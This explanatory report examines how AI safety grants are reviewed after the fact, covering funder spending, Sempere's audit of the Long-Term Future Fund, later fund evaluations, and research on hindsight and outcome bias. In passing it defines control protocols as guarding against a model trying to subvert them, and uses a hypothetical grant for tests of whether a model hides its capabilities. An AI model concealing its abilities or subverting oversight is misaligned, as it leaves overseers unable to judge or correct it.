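# Hindsight bias, credit and conflicts of interest in reviewing AI safety work

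## What does it mean to review AI safety work after the fact?

A retrospective review assesses whether a grant, an organisation or a line of research was worth supporting. Development agencies write them about wells and vaccines, and venture capitalists write something similar for their investors. In AI safety, these reviews have started to matter a good deal because funders use them to decide what to fund next, and the sums have grown very quickly. They are also unusually hard to get right, because the field exists to prevent a catastrophe that nobody has observed, and the people who know enough to judge a piece of work often know the person who did it.

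### The work and the money

In this report, AI safety means work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. The harm might come from misuse, such as someone designing a pathogen with a model's help, or from systems that escape human control. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, the chief executive and president of the field's largest funder, sort the work by its purpose. "Visibility" includes forecasting, tracking AI progress, and evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. "Safeguards" includes technical methods such as interpretability (working out from a network's internal activity what it is computing) and control (protocols that should keep a model's work safe even if the model tries to subvert them), as well as governance work on company safety frameworks, national laws and international institutions. "Capacity"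 means people and institutions, which in practice is largely fellowships, courses and career grants. Reviewing a technical paper has little in common with reviewing a summer training programme, and a favourable verdict on one is almost no evidence about the other.

The funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older reviews use the old name. It has funded AI safety since 2015, mostly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Technical safety research received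 only part of this funding, which Berger put at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

The other philanthropic funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, and Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors" who choose grants independently. Coefficient Giving appealed to other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), describing itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and adding that new funders could correct its blind spots. Companies and governments also fund safety work, through teams inside Anthropic,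 Google DeepMind and OpenAI and through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who does the reviewing

Funders can review their own decisions, as Berger (2025) did in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. He wrote that, in retrospect, his organisation had been too slow to spend on technical AI safety research, on which it spent roughly $50 million in 2024. He attributed this mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had produced. On the second point, he thought the organisation had not updated fast enough on how AI progress was changing the potential returns to such work.

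There are really two retrospective reviews in that passage. An earlier, unfavourable one helped to hold spending down, and Berger's later one counted the restraint as a mistake. If the later one is right, the earlier one cost the field research that its largest funder could have paid for. (Berger himself added that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.)

A funder knows things about its grants that outsiders don't, including which ones it now regrets. It also chooses which grants to talk about. The October 2025 appeal lists past wins to attract donors.

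An outside audit starts from a fund's full list of grants, so the auditor has to count the failures as well as the successes, but may find little public information about a small grant to one person. A researcher from outside the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took this approach in 2021 to review the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019.

Sometimes a researcher judges a whole agenda, a research programme that many people pursue over years. Paul Christiano did this in January 2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had helped to develop. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics held that it had done more to speed up commercial AI than to make AI safe. Christiano replied that he still stood by his reasons for working on it between 2017 and 2020.

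His reply depends on the distinction between judging a decision ex ante, by what people knew when they made it, and judging it ex post, by what people know later. Berger's "too slow" is an ex post verdict. His complaint that the organisation failed to update is closer to an ex ante one, since it implies that the evidence to act on was already there.

He also wrote that the organisation's early view of AI seemed "very prescient in hindsight", a claim that is harder to assess than it sounds. In 2016, the organisation thought there was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would arrive within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, and even then a single outcome could neither confirm nor refute a forecast of "at least 10%". Berger can fairly point out that AI has advanced quickly since 2016, and that few philanthropists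 were working on the problem at the time.

### Why nobody has a final score

When Coefficient Giving changed its name, it contrasted philanthropy with business. A company that keeps losing money eventually closes, but philanthropy has no single measure of value and has "poor feedback loops", so nothing automatically moves money towards the projects that work. Funders can measure results directly in some causes, such as the lead in people's blood for a programme against lead poisoning. They have nothing comparable to measure when the goal is to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe, and for such causes Coefficient Giving relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against one another.

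Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem of judging safety work, because we would expect another year without a catastrophe whether the work had succeeded or the danger had been small all along. A catastrophe wouldn't show that any particular grant had been a bad idea, either.

Reviewers often rely on proxies for the effects of safety work, and careers are a common one. The training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) started with a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving presents MATS as one of its best early bets, and it may well be. But the 80% figure doesn't measure what alumni have achieved in those jobs. MATS also admits only 4–7% of applicants,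 and people that capable might have entered the field without it.

Adoption is a somewhat closer measure of usefulness. Among the wins in its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving lists Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that evaluators now run on frontier models before release. Their use of it is good evidence that they find it handy, but weaker evidence that it catches the dangers that matter. Citations are weaker evidence still. Coefficient Giving also lists Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI trends, because newspapers, the UK government and the International AI Safety Report have cited it. Those citations show that people pay attention to Epoch's work, but not that anyone decided differently because of it. The list also includes the more than 4,500 people BlueDot Impact has trained through its online courses, though that figure covers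 only the very start of a career.

Another possible measure of results is later funding. In August 2023 four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new interpretability group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the early grant as if it had been a stake in a start-up. By that measure it grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost. This is an odd way to measure results, because the $160 million reflects what Coefficient Giving expects Resolution to do. Manifund's calculation treats that forecast as the outcome of its own regrantors' grant, so if the forecast is wrong, the 53-fold figure is wrong too. Coefficient Giving is more careful with its own totals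 and calls the dollar figures a proxy for the number of good opportunities it finds.

### How few people there are to ask

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and called it low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles raised it to perhaps 70 to 90. Even if the true number is double the upper figure, the profession is very small for the money involved. A billion dollars a year in grants from Coefficient Giving alone is about $17 million per person across 60 people, or $33 million across 30.

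Individual decisions rest on even fewer people. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. There are good reasons to move fast, but a reviewer who later wants to know why a grant looked attractive at the time may have only two people to ask.

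The number of people whose work might be reviewed is uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count from September 2025, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It lists 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and uses their websites to estimate the relevant staff at each. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

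Readers objected in the comments that this counts only people at AI safety organisations and leaves out academics who do the same work under another label. Other errors inflate the number. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI, and the technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40. The commenter who raised the point about academics expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right, and the rise in funding since then has probably raised the true number further.

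Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people, but her guess concerned staffing at AI companies. If the 2025 count is accurate, there is roughly one grantmaker for every 20 to 40 people in the field.

### One grant, four problems

Suppose that in 2022 a funder pays a recent graduate $80,000 to spend a year building tests for whether a language model is hiding what it can do. The grantmaker records a 15% chance that anyone outside the project will ever use them. In 2026 a government institute adopts the tests, and a reviewer tries to judge whether the grant was good.

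The reviewer may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. She reads the old application, finds the need for such tests obvious, and wrongly supposes that any sensible person in 2022 would have given the project better than even odds. The same mistake is easy to make with real cases. Anyone who learns now that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are heading past $1 billion for 2026 may feel that this was bound to happen, yet in March of that year Berger was warning that its AI giving might not increase dramatically.

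Even if she finds the grantmaker's note and accepts the 15%, she can still show outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result beyond what the result shows about the decision's quality. She shows it if she calls the grant excellent when she would have called the identical grant careless had the tests gone unused. Results do carry some information, though. Suppose good grantmakers choose projects that succeed 20% of the time, poor ones choose projects that succeed 10% of the time, and she starts out thinking this grantmaker is equally likely to be either. One success should raise her confidence that the grantmaker is good from 50% to 67%, while one failure should lower it only to 47%. If her confidence moves much further than that after a single grant, she is reading too much into the result.

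She can't tell from any of this what the grant changed. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, grant or organisation. Perhaps a university group was six months away from publishing similar tests, in which case the grant gave the institute a six-month lead. Perhaps another funder was considering the same application and would have approved it. Even a reviewer with a perfect memory and no biases would have this problem, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without the $80,000.

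Finally, suppose the reviewer's employer depends on the same funder. She then has a conflict of interest, a tie of money, employment, friendship, family or intellectual commitment that could sway a reviewer's judgment. Her position creates the conflict, even though she may still judge the grant fairly. A reader who knows about the conflict usually can't tell from the finished review whether it made any difference. Such ties are common in a field this small. In a footnote to the letter that praised MATS, for example, Berger disclosed that his wife had joined its staff in December.

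## What have public reviews of AI safety grants found, and what did they leave out?

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) audited two funding rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) from outside. His audit was quick and openly rough, but he published enough numbers for readers to calculate that the result depends heavily on the grants he couldn't or wouldn't judge.

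### The 2021 audit

Sempere chose the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, made up of 28 grants worth just under $1 million in total. The fund had earlier given mostly to established organisations and published little of its reasoning. A new team then began making more grants, including more speculative ones, and explained them at greater length, so Sempere could compare its written rationales with the results. The grantees had also had at least two years to produce something.

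He briefly searched for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where many people in the field post their work. He consulted few people, both to limit the effort involved and to find out how much an outsider could learn without help. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

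| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

When a reader asked whose expectations these were, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This rule is sensible when grants range from research to conferences, but a grant with a modest aim can be rated as highly in the table as one that changed the field.

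Sempere published his reasoning for two of the 23 grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (his figures work out nearer 8) and thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

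The other was $50,000 to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Sempere found the hub hard to assess because its website was in Russian, so he relied largely on Matyuhin's account. Matyuhin said the grant had kept the hub running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. The hub is only loosely AI safety work, and he doesn't separate the AI safety grants from the rest in his totals.

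He did notice that people who had experience doing what they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. In the comments, he added that researchers whose results were hard to see seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but said he might be rating their research directions as less well defined because they hadn't succeeded. He couldn't easily check, because he had seen only the fund's published descriptions of the grants, not the original applications.

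### How far the gaps move the result

If success means meeting or beating expectations, 11 of the 23 grants succeeded, or 48%. But this counts all six grants with very little information as failures. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 17 of 23, or 74%. Including the five excluded grants would widen the range in both directions.

| How to treat the grants without a verdict | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
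|---|---|---|
| Ignore them and count only the 17 rated grants | 65% | 63% |
| Count the six unknown grants as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Count the six unknown grants as successes | 74% | 76% |
| Add the five excluded grants and count all eleven as failures | 39% | 33% |
| Add the five excluded grants and count all eleven as successes | 79% | 81% |

The range is wider by money because the grants Sempere couldn't trace were larger, averaging about $48,000, against $30,000 for the 17 he rated. Across the two rounds, he had no verdict on $482,900 of $998,650, or 48% of the money, so the fund could have succeeded with anywhere from a third to four-fifths of its money.

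Neither extreme is likely. Sempere was at first inclined to count grants with no visible results as failures, but when he followed up on some of them he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. So some of the six probably produced something. But grantees with no visible results after two years have probably achieved less, on average, than those with some. If half of the six succeeded, which is a guess, the success rate for the 23 grants would be 61% by number.

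Even less information is available about the five excluded grants. Sempere explained that he excluded grants if people had given him personal information about them without expecting him to evaluate them later. This was scrupulous, but it also seems to have removed some of the grants he knew most about.

Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he calculated it. His table gives higher rates, 48% by number of grants and 41% by money. Counting all eleven grants without a verdict as failures lowers these to 39% and 33%, which fit his range. That may be a coincidence, and it would be a harsh assumption for someone who had just found that silence didn't always mean failure. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, while one commenter thought the results were so positive that the fund must be taking too little risk.

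Even with a verdict on every grant, the audit would cover only a small part of the LTFF's eventual grantmaking. According to EA Funds, which housed the fund, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million, by the time it announced its closure in August 2026. The 28 grants in the two rounds Sempere reviewed are about 3% of that, by number and by money. Commenters were already warning in 2021 that the fund had changed a lot since 2018. When the LTFF closed, EA Funds called it "highly impactful" and pointed to the many organisations, projects and people that had received their first funding from it. Sempere's sample is too small and too old to confirm that assessment, though it may well be true.

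### Why so little reaches the public

Sempere wrote a version of his audit that evaluated the grantees one by one. He showed it to some of the LTFF's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful, but he didn't publish it. He expected some grantees to find a public evaluation unfair or stressful. A negative one might also lead other people to treat a grantee badly, when most grantees whose projects failed had probably taken a reasonable risk. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake could do the grantee a lot of harm.

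These are good reasons. The cost is that nobody outside can check the verdicts, and the two examples he did publish both come from the top two categories. A reader can see what he counted as success but has no example of what he counted as failure. Asking permission, as he did with Matyuhin, is considerate but probably makes this worse, because people whose projects went well have less reason to refuse. (Someone who had read the private version said that few of the results were surprising, which is mildly reassuring about the verdicts, though it comes from a person who already knew the field.)

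By contrast, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had announced three years earlier that it no longer planned to conduct and publish an in-depth review of how each grant had performed (Davis 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). When it started making grants, it had assumed it would do so. It changed its plan because of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the whole. The organisation had found that tracking a project closely to its end doesn't teach a funder much if the project was always likely to fail.

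What replaced the reviews was a phone call with the grantee about every six months. Staff then recorded three kinds of thing internally:

- An "update" is news that raises or lowers expectations for the grant.
- A "lesson" is a change in how the grantmaker thinks about giving.
- "Impact" is a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident has made the world better or worse.

Davis expected lessons to be rare. If a grant had a 50% chance of working and failed, that shouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind about how to give. Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing especially informative results, such as lessons or impact that were unusually clear or large.

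Suppose a funder with this policy makes ten grants, each with a 20% chance of success, and eight fail. None of the eight has to produce a lesson, because each was likely to fail. The two successes may well count as clear impact, so someone who reads only what the funder publishes might learn about both of them and none of the failures. Davis's reasoning works for a single grant, but judging whether a hits-based funder succeeds often enough requires counting its failures too.

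Davis also wrote that clear results were the exception, particularly for grants to build a field or influence policy. Much AI safety funding goes to such grants, but none of Davis's examples involves AI. The clearest lesson came from a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States but helped only 58. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, largely because of what it learned from the shortfall. Davis acknowledged in a footnote that two of the participating farms secured 59 more visas after the grant ended. Someone had evidently kept following the grant after the decision not to renew it, which a light check-in system makes less likely.

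When Open Philanthropy renewed a grant, its staff scored the predictions they had made at the start. This practice is valuable, but renewed grants are a favourable sample because funders are less likely to renew grants that have gone badly.

The LTFF had a similar arrangement. When a reader asked about follow-ups, one of its managers replied that he would like to do them but the fund was short of time. He expected to look in detail at how past grants had gone when grantees reapplied. He thought that enough of them would reapply to cover a good share of past grants, and that having a real decision to make would help him evaluate the grants properly.

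He wouldn't see the people who never reapplied. Some of them will have failed, or lost interest and left the field. Others will have done so well that they no longer needed a small fund. The LTFF described its role as seed funding for projects that larger funders could take over once they were ready to grow, so he would have missed some of its best grants as well as some of its worst. It's hard to say which group was larger, and therefore whether reapplicants would make the fund's record look better or worse than it was.

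### Later reviews of funds

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, evaluated the LTFF and a fund that Longview Philanthropy runs for the public. It spent about 10 researcher-days on each evaluation, including planning and correspondence. Because it wanted to decide where donors should give next, it mostly examined how the funds chose their grants, and much less what the grants had achieved.

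Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* credits the LTFF with high-quality applicants and a good basic process for selecting among them, but says the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and was slow to answer applicants. Giving What We Can found fewer problems with Longview's processes. It could find no justifiable reason to prefer one fund over the other for a donor's next dollar, so it recommended both and split its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them. It recommended each partly because it knew of no clearly better alternative, a test that a fund can pass without anyone showing that its past grants worked.

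In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) reports that Longview gave the evaluators some private information on all of the fund's grants and nearly the whole case for several of them. They also saw Longview's internal process documents and its partial or full reasoning for six other grants or investigations. This is far more than Sempere could find with a search engine, but the access required confidentiality, so Townsend couldn't publish the details of individual grants and discussed his two main examples without naming them.

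One was a technical grant. He could follow the argument and looked for significant gaps but found none. However, he had no direct experience of the area and had to take most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. The other grant was several years old, so he could check its results. Longview had forecast what the grantee would achieve but hadn't comprehensively assessed those forecasts afterwards. Townsend assessed them himself using public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level they implied. This tested a judgment Longview had made before the outcome was known, and the result was good, but it covers only one grant. Longview told him that it now verifies its forecasts only when it renews a grant, so forecasts for grants it doesn't renew go unverified. The arrangements at Open Philanthropy and the LTFF leave the same gap.

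Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed at the start. It had started the Longview fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written the fund's public grant reports. It gave up the communications work partway through the evaluation, but it was still comparing a fund it had created with a competitor.

Townsend criticised his own employer despite the conflict. In almost every case where he could see Longview's internal reasoning, it included possible downsides or the case against the grant. The public reports left these out, which he attributed largely to Giving What We Can, which had written them. Few people get to compare a funder's private reasoning with the public account of the same grants, and here the public account was more favourable. This is probably true of some other funders too.

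### One failed grant

Another way to review a fund is to pick a grant that looks bad and try to find out what happened to it. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched the EA Funds grants database and chose a $100,000 grant that the LTFF had approved in July 2022. It went to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae found no mention of the game online except the fund's own entry. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

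The grant's main evaluator replied in the comments and agreed that the lack of output made it "bad in-retrospect". He wrote that he probably wouldn't make the same grant again, but that in 2022 money had been abundant and good projects hard to find, and that most early-stage ventures of this kind fail. Another person at the fund believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. These replies add a good deal to what Nicolae could find from outside, but they come from people with a stake in how the grant is judged. The grant agreement and progress reports, which might settle the matter, weren't public.

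Nicolae wrote that he had found "numerous other cases, many even worse", but he didn't list them, partly because most of the recipients were individuals. Several commenters suspected him of cherry-picking. This was a fair concern because one grant out of more than 820 is almost no evidence of how often the LTFF's grants failed. One commenter asked for a sample that wasn't chosen to make the grants look either good or bad, which is roughly what Sempere had tried to provide. Someone who had searched for published assessments of EA Funds' grants in 2022 had found none by the organisation itself, and learned of Sempere's audit only from this discussion.

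The discussion also showed that the fund collected progress reports from its grantees every six months, and a staff member offered to check Nicolae's unpublished list against them. The fund had also commissioned some retrospective work but had been "unhappy with the results". The staff member didn't say whether the problem was the quality of the work or its findings, but he added that he was looking for better solutions, which suggests it was the quality. He hoped to make public evaluation a priority in the second half of 2024.

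Cost was part of the difficulty. One commenter guessed that a competent reviewer could cover three years of LTFF grants in four to six months for $60,000, or 2% of the money if the fund gave away a million dollars a year. Others thought that donors might not want to pay for it. (Critics can also go deep on a single organisation, as some did with the research group Redwood Research in 2023, but that doesn't help anyone estimate a fund's success rate.)

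### What has appeared since 2025

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) covers two organisations that assess global health charities, and names the LTFF and Longview's fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities. Before Giving What We Can could return to them, both funds announced that they were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that it approached eight possible subjects for evaluation in catastrophic risk that year, and that only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready. It hopes to evaluate several more in early 2027.

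Funders have continued to publish their own accounts. Longview released an annual report, which it described as a top-level overview, on the $1.5 million that 2,171 donors gave to its public fund in 2025. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* consists largely of "spotlights" on individual grantees, many of them working on relations between the great powers. Donors can learn from such reports where their money went, but a spotlight is an awkward format for a grant that achieved nothing, and neither report is a substitute for an audit.

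The LTFF's closure has also made old reviews of it less useful for deciding where to give. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, run by a new team. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team using the same name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. Giving What We Can reached the same conclusion and won't rely on its 2023 evaluation when it assesses the successor. But some of the LTFF's managers still make grants elsewhere, so its record remains relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust them with money.

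The new fund promises to be more open than the old one was. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports that break down grants by cause, size and assessed impact, with representative write-ups of what it funded and why. The first should appear before the end of 2026. Grants that the fund and the grantee agree to keep private will appear only in the aggregate figures, so outside reviewers won't be able to judge them individually.

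## How much does knowing the outcome distort a reviewer's judgment?

The people who reviewed the grants described so far could all find out how a grant had turned out before they judged it. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how knowing an outcome affects people's sense of how likely it was. The typical distortion is modest, but people rarely notice it in themselves, and asking them to set the outcome aside hardly helps.

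### The original experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave Israeli students short passages about events they were unlikely to know about, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each student estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. For the rest, Fischhoff added a sentence stating that one of the four outcomes had happened. He varied which one, so most of these students received a false report.

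| Outcome of the Gurkha campaign | Average estimate with no report | Average estimate after a report that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the false reports also raised the estimates. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across four events and several groups of students, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, less than half the increase for the British victory.

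The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, one group of students rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 with no report, 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won. A grant reviewer could easily do the same with an old application, deciding after the project failed that its thin methods section had been the part to worry about.

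Fischhoff then asked a new class to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The average increase was still 9.2 points. When he asked another class to guess how students who hadn't known the outcome had answered, the average increase was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to a reviewer's, because she has to work out how a decision looked to somebody who couldn't know what she knows.

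In another 1975 paper, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed hadn't. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had.

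A funder whose staff remembered their forecasts this way would see little reason to change how it chooses grants. Fischhoff returned to this danger in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) and warned of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, used 890 participants to rerun the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found the bias again. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded from their own attempt that the original experiment doesn't replicate well. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The many later studies by other researchers are therefore stronger evidence for hindsight bias than Fischhoff's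 original passages.

### How large is the effect?

In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17, which they called small. Here r is a correlation that would be 0 if knowing the outcome made no difference. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found that judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by an average of 0.39 standard deviations.

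The two analyses found effects of similar size but reported them on different scales. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to 0.39. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

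Both analyses also found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which resemble grant reviews more closely. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated the share of people who would make a different decision because of the bias. It ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and on what people learned about the outcome. A bias of this size would seldom change the decision in a clear case, but it could in a close one. Reviewing more grants wouldn't average it out, because it makes whatever happened look more predictable each time.

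In the earlier example of the $80,000 grant for tests of whether a model is hiding what it can do, the grantmaker had written down a 15% chance that anyone outside the project would use the tests. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The same shift would turn 15% into about 26%, and the largest shift he measured would turn it into 38%. A reviewer who thought any sensible person would have put the chance above 50% would be making a much bigger mistake than Fischhoff's typical participant.

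The bias extends to judgments of research results. In a 1977 experiment, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described studies to people and either told them the results or asked them to imagine them. People who believed the results were real found them less surprising. Chen and colleagues repeated this with 608 participants, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records the replication as a success, with an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. In a review, the bias would work against successful projects. A reviewer may find a finished paper's result obvious, conclude that nobody learned anything from the grant, and so underrate it.

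The evidence is mixed on whether experts show less hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, using a tighter definition of expertise, found no relationship. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, think the effect of expertise depends on how clear and frequent an expert's feedback is. They describe an experiment in which baseball players predicted where each ball they hit in a simulator would land, saw where it went, and then tried to recall their prediction. Expert players showed less bias than novices. A batter finds out within seconds whether he was right, whereas an AI safety grantmaker may wait years for an ambiguous answer, so grantmaking experience probably does little to reduce the bias.

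Roese and Vohs also report that the bias grows as more time passes between an event and the judgment, because people forget the details and keep the gist. They suggest that the best time for a retrospective judgment may be within a few hours of the event, which is too soon to review a research grant.

### What the bias looks like in a review

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components: misremembering one's own forecast (memory distortion), believing that nothing else could have happened (inevitability), and believing that one saw the result coming (foreseeability). They acknowledge that the evidence for separating the three is still sparse. The division is useful, though, because each component would lead a reviewer to write something different, and a written forecast corrects only some of them.

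With memory distortion, a grantmaker might write down an estimate of 15% in 2022 and sincerely recall it as 30% in 2026. This is the easiest kind of hindsight bias to catch, because the note shows the original estimate. Without a note, no one can detect the error.

Inevitability here is the belief that the outcome had to happen. A reviewer might write that a line of interpretability research could never have worked on large models. She may be right, or she may have found a neat explanation for a failure that had several causes, including bad luck. The grantmaker's 15% estimate can't settle this, because he may have been wrong. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is stronger when people can tell a coherent story about why something happened, and that even a surprising result can come to seem inevitable once somebody has explained it. This is awkward for anyone writing a retrospective, because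 most of the work is finding explanations.

Foreseeability, a belief about what a person could have known, is the belief that leads most directly to blame. It seems to depend on who is judging. In some studies, people who had controlled a situation that went badly said nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders said they had known all along. Other studies conflict with this pattern, which Roese and Vohs offer as one of two possible explanations for the contradictory results.

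If the pattern holds, an outside critic should judge a failed grant more harshly than its funder does. This happened with the LTFF's grant for a video game, which the critic found plainly bad and the fund's evaluator defended by pointing to the conditions of 2022. The pattern is a reason to discount both views a little, though either could still be correct.

Hindsight can also make people think something became clear earlier than it did. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched a sequence of events, repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was, and later tried to reproduce their estimates. They accurately recalled the pattern of their rising confidence but placed each rise too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so the result is weak evidence about research funding. But if the same thing happens over years, it bears on Berger's complaint that Open Philanthropy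 hadn't updated fast enough on AI progress, because evidence that became clear in 2024 might now seem to have been clear in 2022.

Correcting hindsight bias doesn't remove outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, analysed answers from 282 people in Britain and Germany shortly after the 2012 Games. People judged the decision to choose London more favourably if they thought the Games had gone well and, independently, if they thought a good result had been foreseeable. Perceived success was the stronger predictor. The study only measured correlations, but it suggests that a reviewer who recovers the original forecast has corrected the smaller of the two biases.

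### Expectations reconstructed afterwards

Even a mild verdict such as "as successful as expected" depends on what someone thinks people expected. Sempere gave that verdict to the Moscow community hub in his audit of the LTFF. The fund's written rationales stated what each grant was for. But if the fund didn't also record how likely it thought success was, or how much success it hoped for, the reviewer has to estimate this himself after learning the result.

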